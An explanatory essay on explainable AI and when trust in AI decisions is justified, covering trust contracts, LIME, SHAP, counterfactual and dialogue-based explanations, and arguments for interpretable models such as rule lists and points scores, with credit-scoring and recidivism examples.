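# Explainable AI and justified trust in AI decisions

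## What it means for trust in an AI decision to be justified

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Most systems now in use learn a model from data, and the model is usually a calculation with so many interacting parts that even its developers cannot follow how a given input led to a given output. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Advocates of explanation hope it will give people good grounds for trusting these systems or refusing to, but whether it can depends on what counts as good grounds.

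When a credit-scoring model rates a loan application as likely to end in default, the loan officer may turn the applicant down. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses credit scoring to show that two people may have to trust the same model but risk different losses. The officer uses the model's advice, and a wrong score may lead her to lend to somebody who never repays. The applicant is the subject of that advice, and a wrong score can deny him a loan he deserved or a fair interest rate. The officer also has more evidence for judging the model, because she sees hundreds of scores and can compare many of them with later repayments, while the applicant sees only his own.

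### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system's decision when they would lose something if it were wrong. This definition comes from research on trust between people. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) takes it from Mayer and colleagues, who described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Trust therefore requires that something is at stake and that the person has some choice. A loan applicant with no other lender to turn to is subject to the model's decision whether or not he trusts it.

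Reliance is acting on the system's advice. Observers can see reliance, but trust is an attitude, and a person can rely on a system without trusting it, as an officer does when her manager orders her to follow the score. Miller notes that the trust people report in experiments often does not match what they do. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice; following incorrect advice is overreliance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, expresses appropriate reliance as two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

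Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what someone trusts it to do, whatever anyone believes about it. The loan officer may or may not believe the system has this ability, and the system may or may not have it, so there are four possible cases.

| | The model scores applicants well | The model scores applicants badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer trusts it** | She puts good advice to use | She refuses sound applicants and lends to bad risks |
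| **The officer distrusts it** | She throws good advice away | Her distrust protects the bank and the applicants |

Raising trust helps only the officer who distrusts a good model, and it does harm if the model is bad. Miller therefore argues that showing one explanation method produces more trust than another is meaningless unless we know how much trust the model deserved, and that a good method should lower trust in a model that is worse than its users first believed. Trust is justified when it is held for good reasons that track the system's trustworthiness, which includes distrusting the system where it fails.

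### Trust in what, and caused by what

A model may score applicants well in one respect and not in another. Jacovi and Miller therefore argue that trust in AI is always trust that the system will keep some contract. A contract is any behaviour people expect of the system, whether the expectation comes from a law, a published specification or an unspoken social norm. In their formal definition, a model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to that contract if she believes it has this capability and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. The contract includes the context of use, since a medical classifier may be accurate for patients who resemble those in its training data and poor for the rest.

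The officer and the applicant can disagree about the model and both be right. The officer's contract might be that the score predicts default, and the applicant's that race plays no part in it, and a model can satisfy the first while violating the second. Jacovi and Miller treat the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, which cover areas such as privacy, robustness, fairness and accountability, as a source of contracts worth writing down. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), trust between people rests on the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity, and only ability carries over easily to software. Contracts ease this difficulty because a model can satisfy a contract without having good will.

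Even when the contract is only that the model be correct, trusting it requires a way to tell the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. An officer who knows only the average should ignore the model, but one who knows the pattern can follow it for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time. An explanation might help the officer tell the good cases from the bad, but so might a table of past accuracy by group, and much of the dispute over explainable AI is about which of the two serves people better.

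Trust in an accurate system can still be unjustified. Suppose a developer builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and the officer trusts the model because of the interface. Her trust is correct, but if the model became inaccurate, the interface would look the same and she would still trust it. Jacovi and Miller call such trust unwarranted. Warranted trust is caused by the system's trustworthiness, so it would fall if the trustworthiness fell. They cite a study of a clinical display by Ghassemi and colleagues, in which the interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising the doctors' accuracy.

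This causal definition yields a test:

1. Measure how far people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

The test can reveal a problem that the four-way table misses. The officer with the handsome screen belongs in the table's best cell because she trusts a model that deserves it, and only a change in the model would expose the flaw in her trust. But the test has limits. Trust might move in the right direction and still be far too high throughout. Warranted trust is also not quite the same as justified trust, a distinction Ferrario and Loi emphasize in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. An officer may lose confidence in a failing model because her colleagues have started to grumble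 about it. The failure then caused her distrust, although she could give no good reason for it.

The people in the experiment must also have something to lose. Jacovi and Miller think that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They reviewed ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets for interpretable language systems, and found only two or three tasks that were both laborious enough for a person to need help and serious enough for a mistake to matter.

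The test also assumes that someone can say what the right decision would have been. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept this assumption for well-defined decisions but object to extending it to others. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The idea of a contract can partly account for this case, since the tool kept a contract about distance when the hiker needed one about safety. It is harder to apply to Benk and Sokol's other concern, decisions in which people discover what they want only while deciding, because nobody could have written the contract beforehand. Lending is closer to a well-defined decision because a borrower either repays or does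 not, but nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from a record

A patient might trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her diagnosis, or because she has a long history of getting diagnoses right. Jacovi and Miller find the same two sources of warranted trust in AI. They call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's observable reasoning and extrinsic when it comes from its behaviour.

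Intrinsic trust requires a person to understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning must match her prior idea of how to make a sound decision. Someone who knows that the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to its meaning can check whether a model ignores it. But even a clear and accurate explanation can give a reader no grounds for trust if she has no such prior idea. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree for a task that takes expert knowledge and be no better placed to trust it, because she doesn't know what good reasoning on that task would look like.

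Extrinsic trust is, in their phrase, "trust in the evaluation scheme". It may rest on an expert's opinion, the model's results in actual use, or its results on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers. Developers can build test sets around a particular contract, for example by comparing error rates across racial groups. Each kind of evidence can fail. Test cases may not resemble the ones the model will meet, conditions may change after the test, and the measure may not reflect the contract. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures that no system can satisfy together.

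The officer can draw on both sources. The applicant has no record of his own to consult, so unless he takes an auditor's word for the model, he has only what the bank tells him about his refusal. The case for explanation is strongest for people in his position. Jacovi and Miller consider explanation uniquely suited to giving ordinary users intrinsic trust, though they grant that tests and expert authority can also warrant trust.

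### Explanations, faithful and plausible

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, meant for a person, of how and why the system reached it. Developers can produce a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method after training the model. They can also use an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, which needs no separate method because a person can follow its whole calculation.

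The faithfulness of an explanation is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then produces similar ones for a model's decisions. Its text will be convincing, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend will take it for the model's reasoning. They also hold that perfect faithfulness is out of reach because every explanation simplifies, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is and for which cases.

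One of their thought experiments shows how faithfulness bears on trust. A system supposedly highlights the words that mattered to its decision, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People will find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they will accept more of the correct decisions and fewer of the wrong ones. Their reliance on the system improves although every explanation is false, so such an improvement doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. By the causal test their trust may even count as warranted, but the reasons they would give for it are untrue, and nothing guarantees that the correlation between highlighting and correctness would survive a change in the system.

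*Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) argues that explanations need their own contracts, stating what they can be trusted to do. A method that tells a rejected loan applicant what to change to get the loan is not guaranteed to identify the factors that weighed most in the decision or to reveal errors in the model. An applicant who assumes it does either trusts the explanation too much.

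### Where the promise came from

The idea that people's trust should match what a system can do comes from earlier research on automation in work and industrial settings, as Benk and Sokol note. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, made such trust a stated aim of its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought systems that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. The intended users were end users who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. The call was therefore meant to serve people in the loan officer's position, not the applicant's.

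*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Users of the finished systems were meant to know when they succeed, when they fail and when to trust them. The evaluators planned to compare the same system with and without explanations, and to measure appropriate trust as well as satisfaction, understanding and task performance. The stated aim was therefore justified trust. But the abstract of the programme's retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), gives the goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems, without specifying that the trust should be appropriate. By then the programme's user studies had involved 12,700 participants. The first lesson Turek lists from them, in the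 DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. This preference does not show whether the explanations helped anyone trust the right decisions.

There are five competing views on how to give people good grounds for trusting an AI decision. The first is to keep the complex model and explain its decisions afterwards. The second is to use a model simple enough for people to read directly. The third is to draw explanations from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things, such as "drug A – inhibits – protein P". The fourth is to have the system give moral reasons for its decisions, and the fifth is to put tested reliability ahead of explanation. These views differ on whether explanations describe what the system actually did, how anyone could measure whether trust is justified, whether explanations help people tell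 right decisions from wrong ones, and when people can check the explanations they receive.

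## The case for explaining a finished model's decisions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the most accurate models on large datasets are often complex ones that people cannot easily interpret, such as deep neural networks. A bank that insisted on an interpretable model might therefore refuse loans to more people who would have repaid. Supporters of post-hoc explanation want the bank to keep the more accurate model and explain each decision. Many post-hoc methods only feed inputs to the model and record the outputs, so they also work on a model that the bank has bought and cannot inspect.

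### Right for the wrong reasons

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on cases held back from training. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that this is not enough, because the held-back cases often share the flaws of the training data. They cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. A model could do well on the test by using the ID number and then fail on new patients. A developer would be unlikely to notice this in the raw data, but a doctor who saw "patient ID" among the reasons for a diagnosis would know something was wrong.

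Ribeiro and colleagues explained individual predictions of a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-back messages, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, when guessing would have given 50%. A second version, trained without many such misleading words, scored lower on the held-back messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who chose between them by their scores on the held-back messages would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

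This use of explanations works only if the reader already knows that a message header is not evidence of anyone's religion. Jacovi and Miller require such prior knowledge for intrinsic trust.

Researchers have since found the same fault in medical models. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that systems that reportedly detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team first saw accuracy drop on new datasets. Edited images and heat maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affected a model's output, then helped them find the cause.

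Explanations can also be the first evidence of a flaw. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied foundation models, which are large general models that other developers build on. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The team built a COVID-19 classifier on a foundation model for X-rays, and its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over people with and without the disease. It made no errors on scans from one of its two sources, but among scans from the other, it wrongly flagged 40% of the people who did not have COVID-19. Explanations showed that the problem came from the foundation model, which rated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had text printed on them. Comparing error rates by source would also have revealed the weakness, but that would have required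 knowing where each scan came from, which the explanations did not.

Their second case was a program that looks for manufacturing defects in photographs of products. It missed 4% of the defects in the original test. Explanations showed that part of its defect scores came from very fine detail in irrelevant background, which suggested that it might fail if that detail changed. Kauffmann and colleagues then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a version that smooths such detail away. The program now missed 26% of the defects, even though the images were better.

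### LIME: a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It assumes that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. To explain one prediction, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, patches of a photograph or items on a loan application.
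2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts hidden.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Find the simple formula that best reproduces the recorded outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies most. The formula is usually a sum with one number for each of a few parts.
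6. Show the person those numbers.

In symbols, step 5 chooses the formula *g* that minimises Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *f* is the model, *z* runs over the altered copies and π(*z*) is each copy's weight. Limiting the number of parts in the formula keeps it short enough to read.

A loan model with only two inputs, income and debt, can illustrate this with invented numbers. An applicant scores 0.55, where higher is better, and LIME records how the score changes when one or both inputs are hidden.

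| What the model receives | Model's score | Weight in the fit | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.555 |
| Income only | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.690 |
| Debt only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.390 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.525 |

The best formula starts at 0.525, adds 0.165 if the model receives the income and subtracts 0.135 if it receives the debt. The loan officer can conclude that, for this application and slight variations on it, the stated income raises the score and the stated debt lowers it by roughly those amounts. She doesn't learn how the model treats very different applicants or whether income should count that much. She must judge the weight of income from her own knowledge of lending.

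Even the conclusion about this application holds only if the formula fits the model well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no simple formula that fits when a model is highly irregular near the case in question, and they suggest showing people an estimate of how well the formula fits. The choice of parts can also exclude the true reason from the explanation. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

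In the paper's best-known experiment, now a decade old, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that led to the prediction.

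| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' trust fell, as it should have, and most of them could now give the right reason for their distrust. This is close to what justified trust requires. But no group saw the same sort of explanation for a good classifier, so we don't know whether LIME would have lowered trust in that one too. Nor did any group look at the ten pictures a second time without explanations, which might have been enough for some students to suspect the snow.

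Another of their experiments tested whether people without such training could use explanations to repair a model. Online workers read explanations of the flawed religion classifier and marked words it should ignore. After three rounds, averaging 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers were more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

### Shapley values: dividing the credit

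LIME's numbers depend on how its user sets the weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues had no theoretical basis for calling one setting correct. Lundberg and Lee looked for that basis in game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players. The payoff is the difference between the score the model gave and the score it would give with no information about the applicant.

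With the invented scores from the table above, the payoff is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. SHAP divides it among the inputs by revealing them one at a time and crediting each with the change it causes in the score. That change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
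| Debt, then income | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| **Average** | **+0.175** | **−0.125** |

The credits account for the whole score, since 0.50 + 0.175 − 0.125 = 0.55. For a model with *M* inputs, the credit φ of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when it receives only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

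Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the numbers sum to the model's output. Second, a missing input gets no credit. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its credit does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first or third property. In the loan example, LIME's formula gave 0.555 for an application that the model scored at 0.55, which violates the first. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values, so the two methods differ less than they seem to.

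The theorem doesn't specify how to compute a score from "income only", and most models need a value for every input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, stresses that the proof takes some rule for this as given and that the choice matters. One rule averages the model's scores over people with the same income as the applicant, using each person's own debt. A simpler rule combines his income with the debt of each person in the data and averages the resulting scores. If high earners tend to have large debts, the two rules give different answers. Suppose the second rule changed the income-only score from 0.70 to 0.60 and left the other three scores unchanged. Income would then get +0.125 and debt −0.075. Both divisions satisfy all three properties, so an officer who reads "income: +0.175" needs to know which rule produced it.

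If she does know, she may believe that information about this applicant's income raised his score by 0.175, averaged over the orders. This figure compares his income with an unknown income rather than a higher one, so she cannot conclude that earning more would help him, or by how much. Lundberg and Lee write that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust", but their theorem is about dividing credit. Their user studies compared the method's output with human intuition, which tests plausibility more than trust.

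### Counterfactuals and examples

A refused applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to the decision than about what he can do next. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling him the smallest change to his application that would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a bank refused a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future, and none of these aims requires the applicant to know how the model works.

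To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application *x′* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ · [*f*(*x′*) − *y′*]² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term measures how far the new score is from the desired score *y′*, and the second measures how far the new application is from the real one, *x*. The program increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. To measure the distance between applications, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each item by that item's typical spread across applicants and adding up the results. This measure favours explanations that change only a few items, which are easier to understand. The nearest alternative may be useless if it changes something the applicant cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several.

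The applicant can conclude from the example that the same model would have approved his application if his income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. If the bank recorded his income wrongly, he has grounds to contest the refusal. He cannot conclude that a raise will get him the loan next year, because the bank may have changed its model by then, and a new job may change other items on his form. As Natarajan and colleagues warned, he also cannot assume that income weighed most in the decision. A counterfactual can also seem to contradict a Shapley value. If the bank lends only above 0.60, it may tell the applicant who scored 0.55 that a higher income would have been enough, although the Shapley value for his income was +0.175. Both can be true, because his income raised his score relative to having no information about it, but not enough to reach the bank's threshold.

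A counterfactual also doesn't show that the reason for a model's decision was a good one. Wachter and colleagues mention somebody who believes a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn, a reason that explains the belief but doesn't justify it.

They also tested how far counterfactuals can reveal discrimination. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam results and race, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. Once they restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although the same network made the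 predictions. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is therefore not evidence that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

Example-based explanations show a person other cases for comparison. *Towards Responsible AI* (de Brito Duarte, 2023) describes two forms, which show either similar cases with the same prediction or slightly different cases with another prediction. A loan officer might see three past applicants who resemble the current one and whom the model also rated as bad risks. She can reasonably believe that the model gave them similar scores. If the bank lent to them anyway, she can also check whether they repaid, which would be evidence about the model's accuracy on such cases. But she doesn't learn which of their shared features affected the rating.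 In Kauffmann and colleagues' study, two of the COVID-19 scans would have looked like a reassuring pair because both patients had the disease. Only a further explanation revealed that the model had matched them by printed text.

These methods can also affect people's attitudes without affecting their actions. In de Brito Duarte's experiment with 211 people, LIME explanations raised the trust participants reported, but they followed the system's advice about as often as those who saw no explanations.

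### Explanation as dialogue

A list of numbers may leave a reader with unanswered questions. Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *X-ToM* that an effective explanation is a conversation that takes account of what the listener has already understood. The system's name refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe. DARPA's explainable AI programme supported the work.

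X-ToM works with a vision system that recognises people's body parts, poses and actions in photographs. It records the vision system's interpretation of the photograph and separately estimates what the user has understood. The user sees a blurred version and has to decide, for instance, whether the person is walking or running. She might ask where the left arm is, and X-ToM responds by sharpening a small circle of the picture. The circle can show the arm itself, smaller parts from which the vision system inferred the arm, or the larger region around it. After each question, X-ToM updates its estimate of the user's understanding and uses it to choose the next circle. It learned to choose by trial and error with online workers, and it received more reward when they solved the task, felt confident and were satisfied.

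In 500 test games, users solved 81.3% of the tasks and needed 10.5 circles on average. With a version that did not model the user's understanding, they solved 77.1% and needed 28 circles, so modeling it mainly made the explanations shorter.

Akula and colleagues then measured whether users had learned when the vision system succeeds and when it fails. Justified positive trust is the share of the system's successes that the user predicts, and justified negative trust is the share of its failures that the user predicts. Suppose a model is right on 80 images and wrong on 20, and a user predicts 72 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Her justified positive trust is 72/80 = 0.90, and her justified negative trust is 5/20 = 0.25, so she would accept 15 of the 20 wrong answers.

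A single accuracy figure would not show this. She predicts 77 of the 100 results correctly, while somebody who assumed the model is always right would predict 80 correctly. That person would have a justified positive trust of 1.00 and a justified negative trust of zero, and would catch none of the model's errors.

To compare X-ToM with other explanations, Akula and colleagues recruited 120 people with no background in computer vision and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw only the vision system's answers, another saw the answers with heat maps, and the third used X-ToM. Everyone then predicted what the vision system would do with new pictures. The X-ToM group scored significantly higher on both measures of justified trust. The heat-map group did no better than the group with no explanation.

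This was a striking result for a very popular kind of explanation, but the comparison may have favoured X-ToM. The test covered the three ways the vision system finds a body part, which are exactly what X-ToM's circles were designed to display. X-ToM also differed from the heat maps in content and form, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the dialogue.

A follow-up experiment helps separate the two. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined a dialogue with counterfactuals made of recognisable features. The smallest change that makes an image classifier give a new answer is often too slight for a person to see, so *CX-ToM* described changes in terms such as stripes or horns. For example, adding wool and removing the beard and horns would change the answer from goat to sheep. Non-experts studied 25 images with one type of explanation, then predicted the classifier's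 answers on eight new ones. Each group had only 12 people.

| Explanation | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Grad-CAM, a type of heat map | 29.2% |
| SHAP | 40.9% |
| LIME | 46.1% |
| Feature counterfactuals, without a model of the user | 69.1% |
| Feature counterfactuals, with a model of the user | 72.1% |

Heat maps again gave no significant improvement over no explanation. Most of CX-ToM's advantage came from the counterfactuals, since modelling the user added only three percentage points. The researchers also removed unclear features by hand, which a bank or hospital would have to do as well. CX-ToM reports a single figure for how well people predicted the classifier's successes and failures, so it is unclear whether they got better at predicting its mistakes.

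In both experiments, people predicted a machine's output and lost nothing if they were wrong. They did not have to decide whether to act on it, so the scores measure how well they understood the system, not how willing they were to rely on it.

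## The case for models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions making lending, bail and similar decisions should use interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. The case for post-hoc explanation assumes that a bank would lose accuracy by switching to a simpler model, but Rudin thinks this is usually false for such decisions.

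### Why a separate explanation falls short

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument against explaining black boxes runs as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the model's calculation everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. A separate explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere.
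3. The reader cannot tell whether her own case is one of those places. An explanation that is right for 90% of decisions is wrong for one in ten, and she doesn't know which.
4. She therefore cannot rely on the explanation, or on the model because of it.
5. An interpretable model has no such gap, because its explanation is its own calculation. Where errors can do serious harm, institutions should use one.

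Even an explanation that reproduces every output may give the wrong reasons. COMPAS, a commercial tool used by many US courts, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS scores partly from race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a formula that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. The company keeps its formula secret, so outsiders cannot read it to check whether it uses race.

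The argument is weaker against more limited explanations. LIME is meant to match a model only near one case, and a counterfactual can be exactly true, since the bank can run the model again with a higher income and report the result. Such explanations are incomplete rather than false, but Rudin replies that what they omit can matter. Any of several changes might reverse a refusal, and the bank doesn't know whether the applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. She also shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

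Short models have practical advantages too. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing, which they could see in a readable model.

People won't necessarily trust interpretable models more. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and the decision may be to distrust them. Letting people make that decision is an aim close to justified trust.

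### Two models in full

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, of which the first that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce this one, which predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
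2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

For a hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offences, rule 1 doesn't apply but rule 2 does, so the model predicts a new arrest. If one of those offences was another man's, the 22-year-old can show that the prediction should change, because rule 4 would apply to him with one prior offence.

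A judge can also see the list's oddities. It predicts a new arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. The prediction for her would change to a new arrest when she turned 21 and change back when she turned 24. The judge may conclude, without using a second model, that the list is too crude to affect anyone's bail.

Angelino and colleagues found that rule lists of this kind were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same county's records. But being able to read the list doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

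A computer found the list by minimising the share of people misclassified plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the program calculates how good a list that starts with particular rules could be. If even that limit is worse than the best list found so far, it discards every list with that opening. When no lists remain to check, the program has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better by this measure on the training data, but this does not guarantee accuracy on new people.

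Points scores are another kind of readable model. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which doctors use to estimate the risk of a stroke. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
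| **Risk of stroke** | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A hypothetical 80-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes scores three points, which corresponds to a risk of 5.9%. A panel of experts chose the point values for this score, but Ustun and Rudin use a program that chooses them from data. It searches for small whole numbers that fit past outcomes well, with a penalty for each item used. The program converts a total *s* into a risk with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

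### Why a simple model may be there to find

Whether someone reoffends depends on many things that no record contains, so beyond a certain point the data cannot show that one formula is better than another. In a test on 1,000 people, a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy is only five more correct predictions.

Researchers call the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. Formally, it contains every model *h* of a given type for which

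*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε

where *L* is the error on the data, *h*\* is the best model and ε is a small margin. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. She points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that large sets are common. She presents this as a theory, and even if it is right, the simple model may take a great deal of computing to find. It also gives less reason for hope where outcomes are less noisy, as in recognising a dog in a clear photograph.

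If many models are equally good, an institution must choose among them, and its choice can change a person's result. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this problem using data on 17,542 prison releases in Catalonia. They found 78 points-based scores with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Pairs of scores gave the same prediction for an average of 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. But the points for a given item varied considerably between scores.

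A prisoner who reads his score learns exactly why that model rated him as it did, but an equally accurate model might have scored him on different grounds. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model without identifying the true causes of reoffending. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest of the 78 risk scores, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

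### Whether readable models are less accurate

The evidence for simple models depends on the type of data. They have done well on tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of missed payments, means something by itself. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) used records from Florida and Kentucky to predict six kinds of reoffending over two periods. Black boxes were not significantly better than interpretable models on any of the twelve problems.

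Credit scoring offers a similar case. In 2018, the company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, who competed, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes, and her team's interpretable model won a prize.

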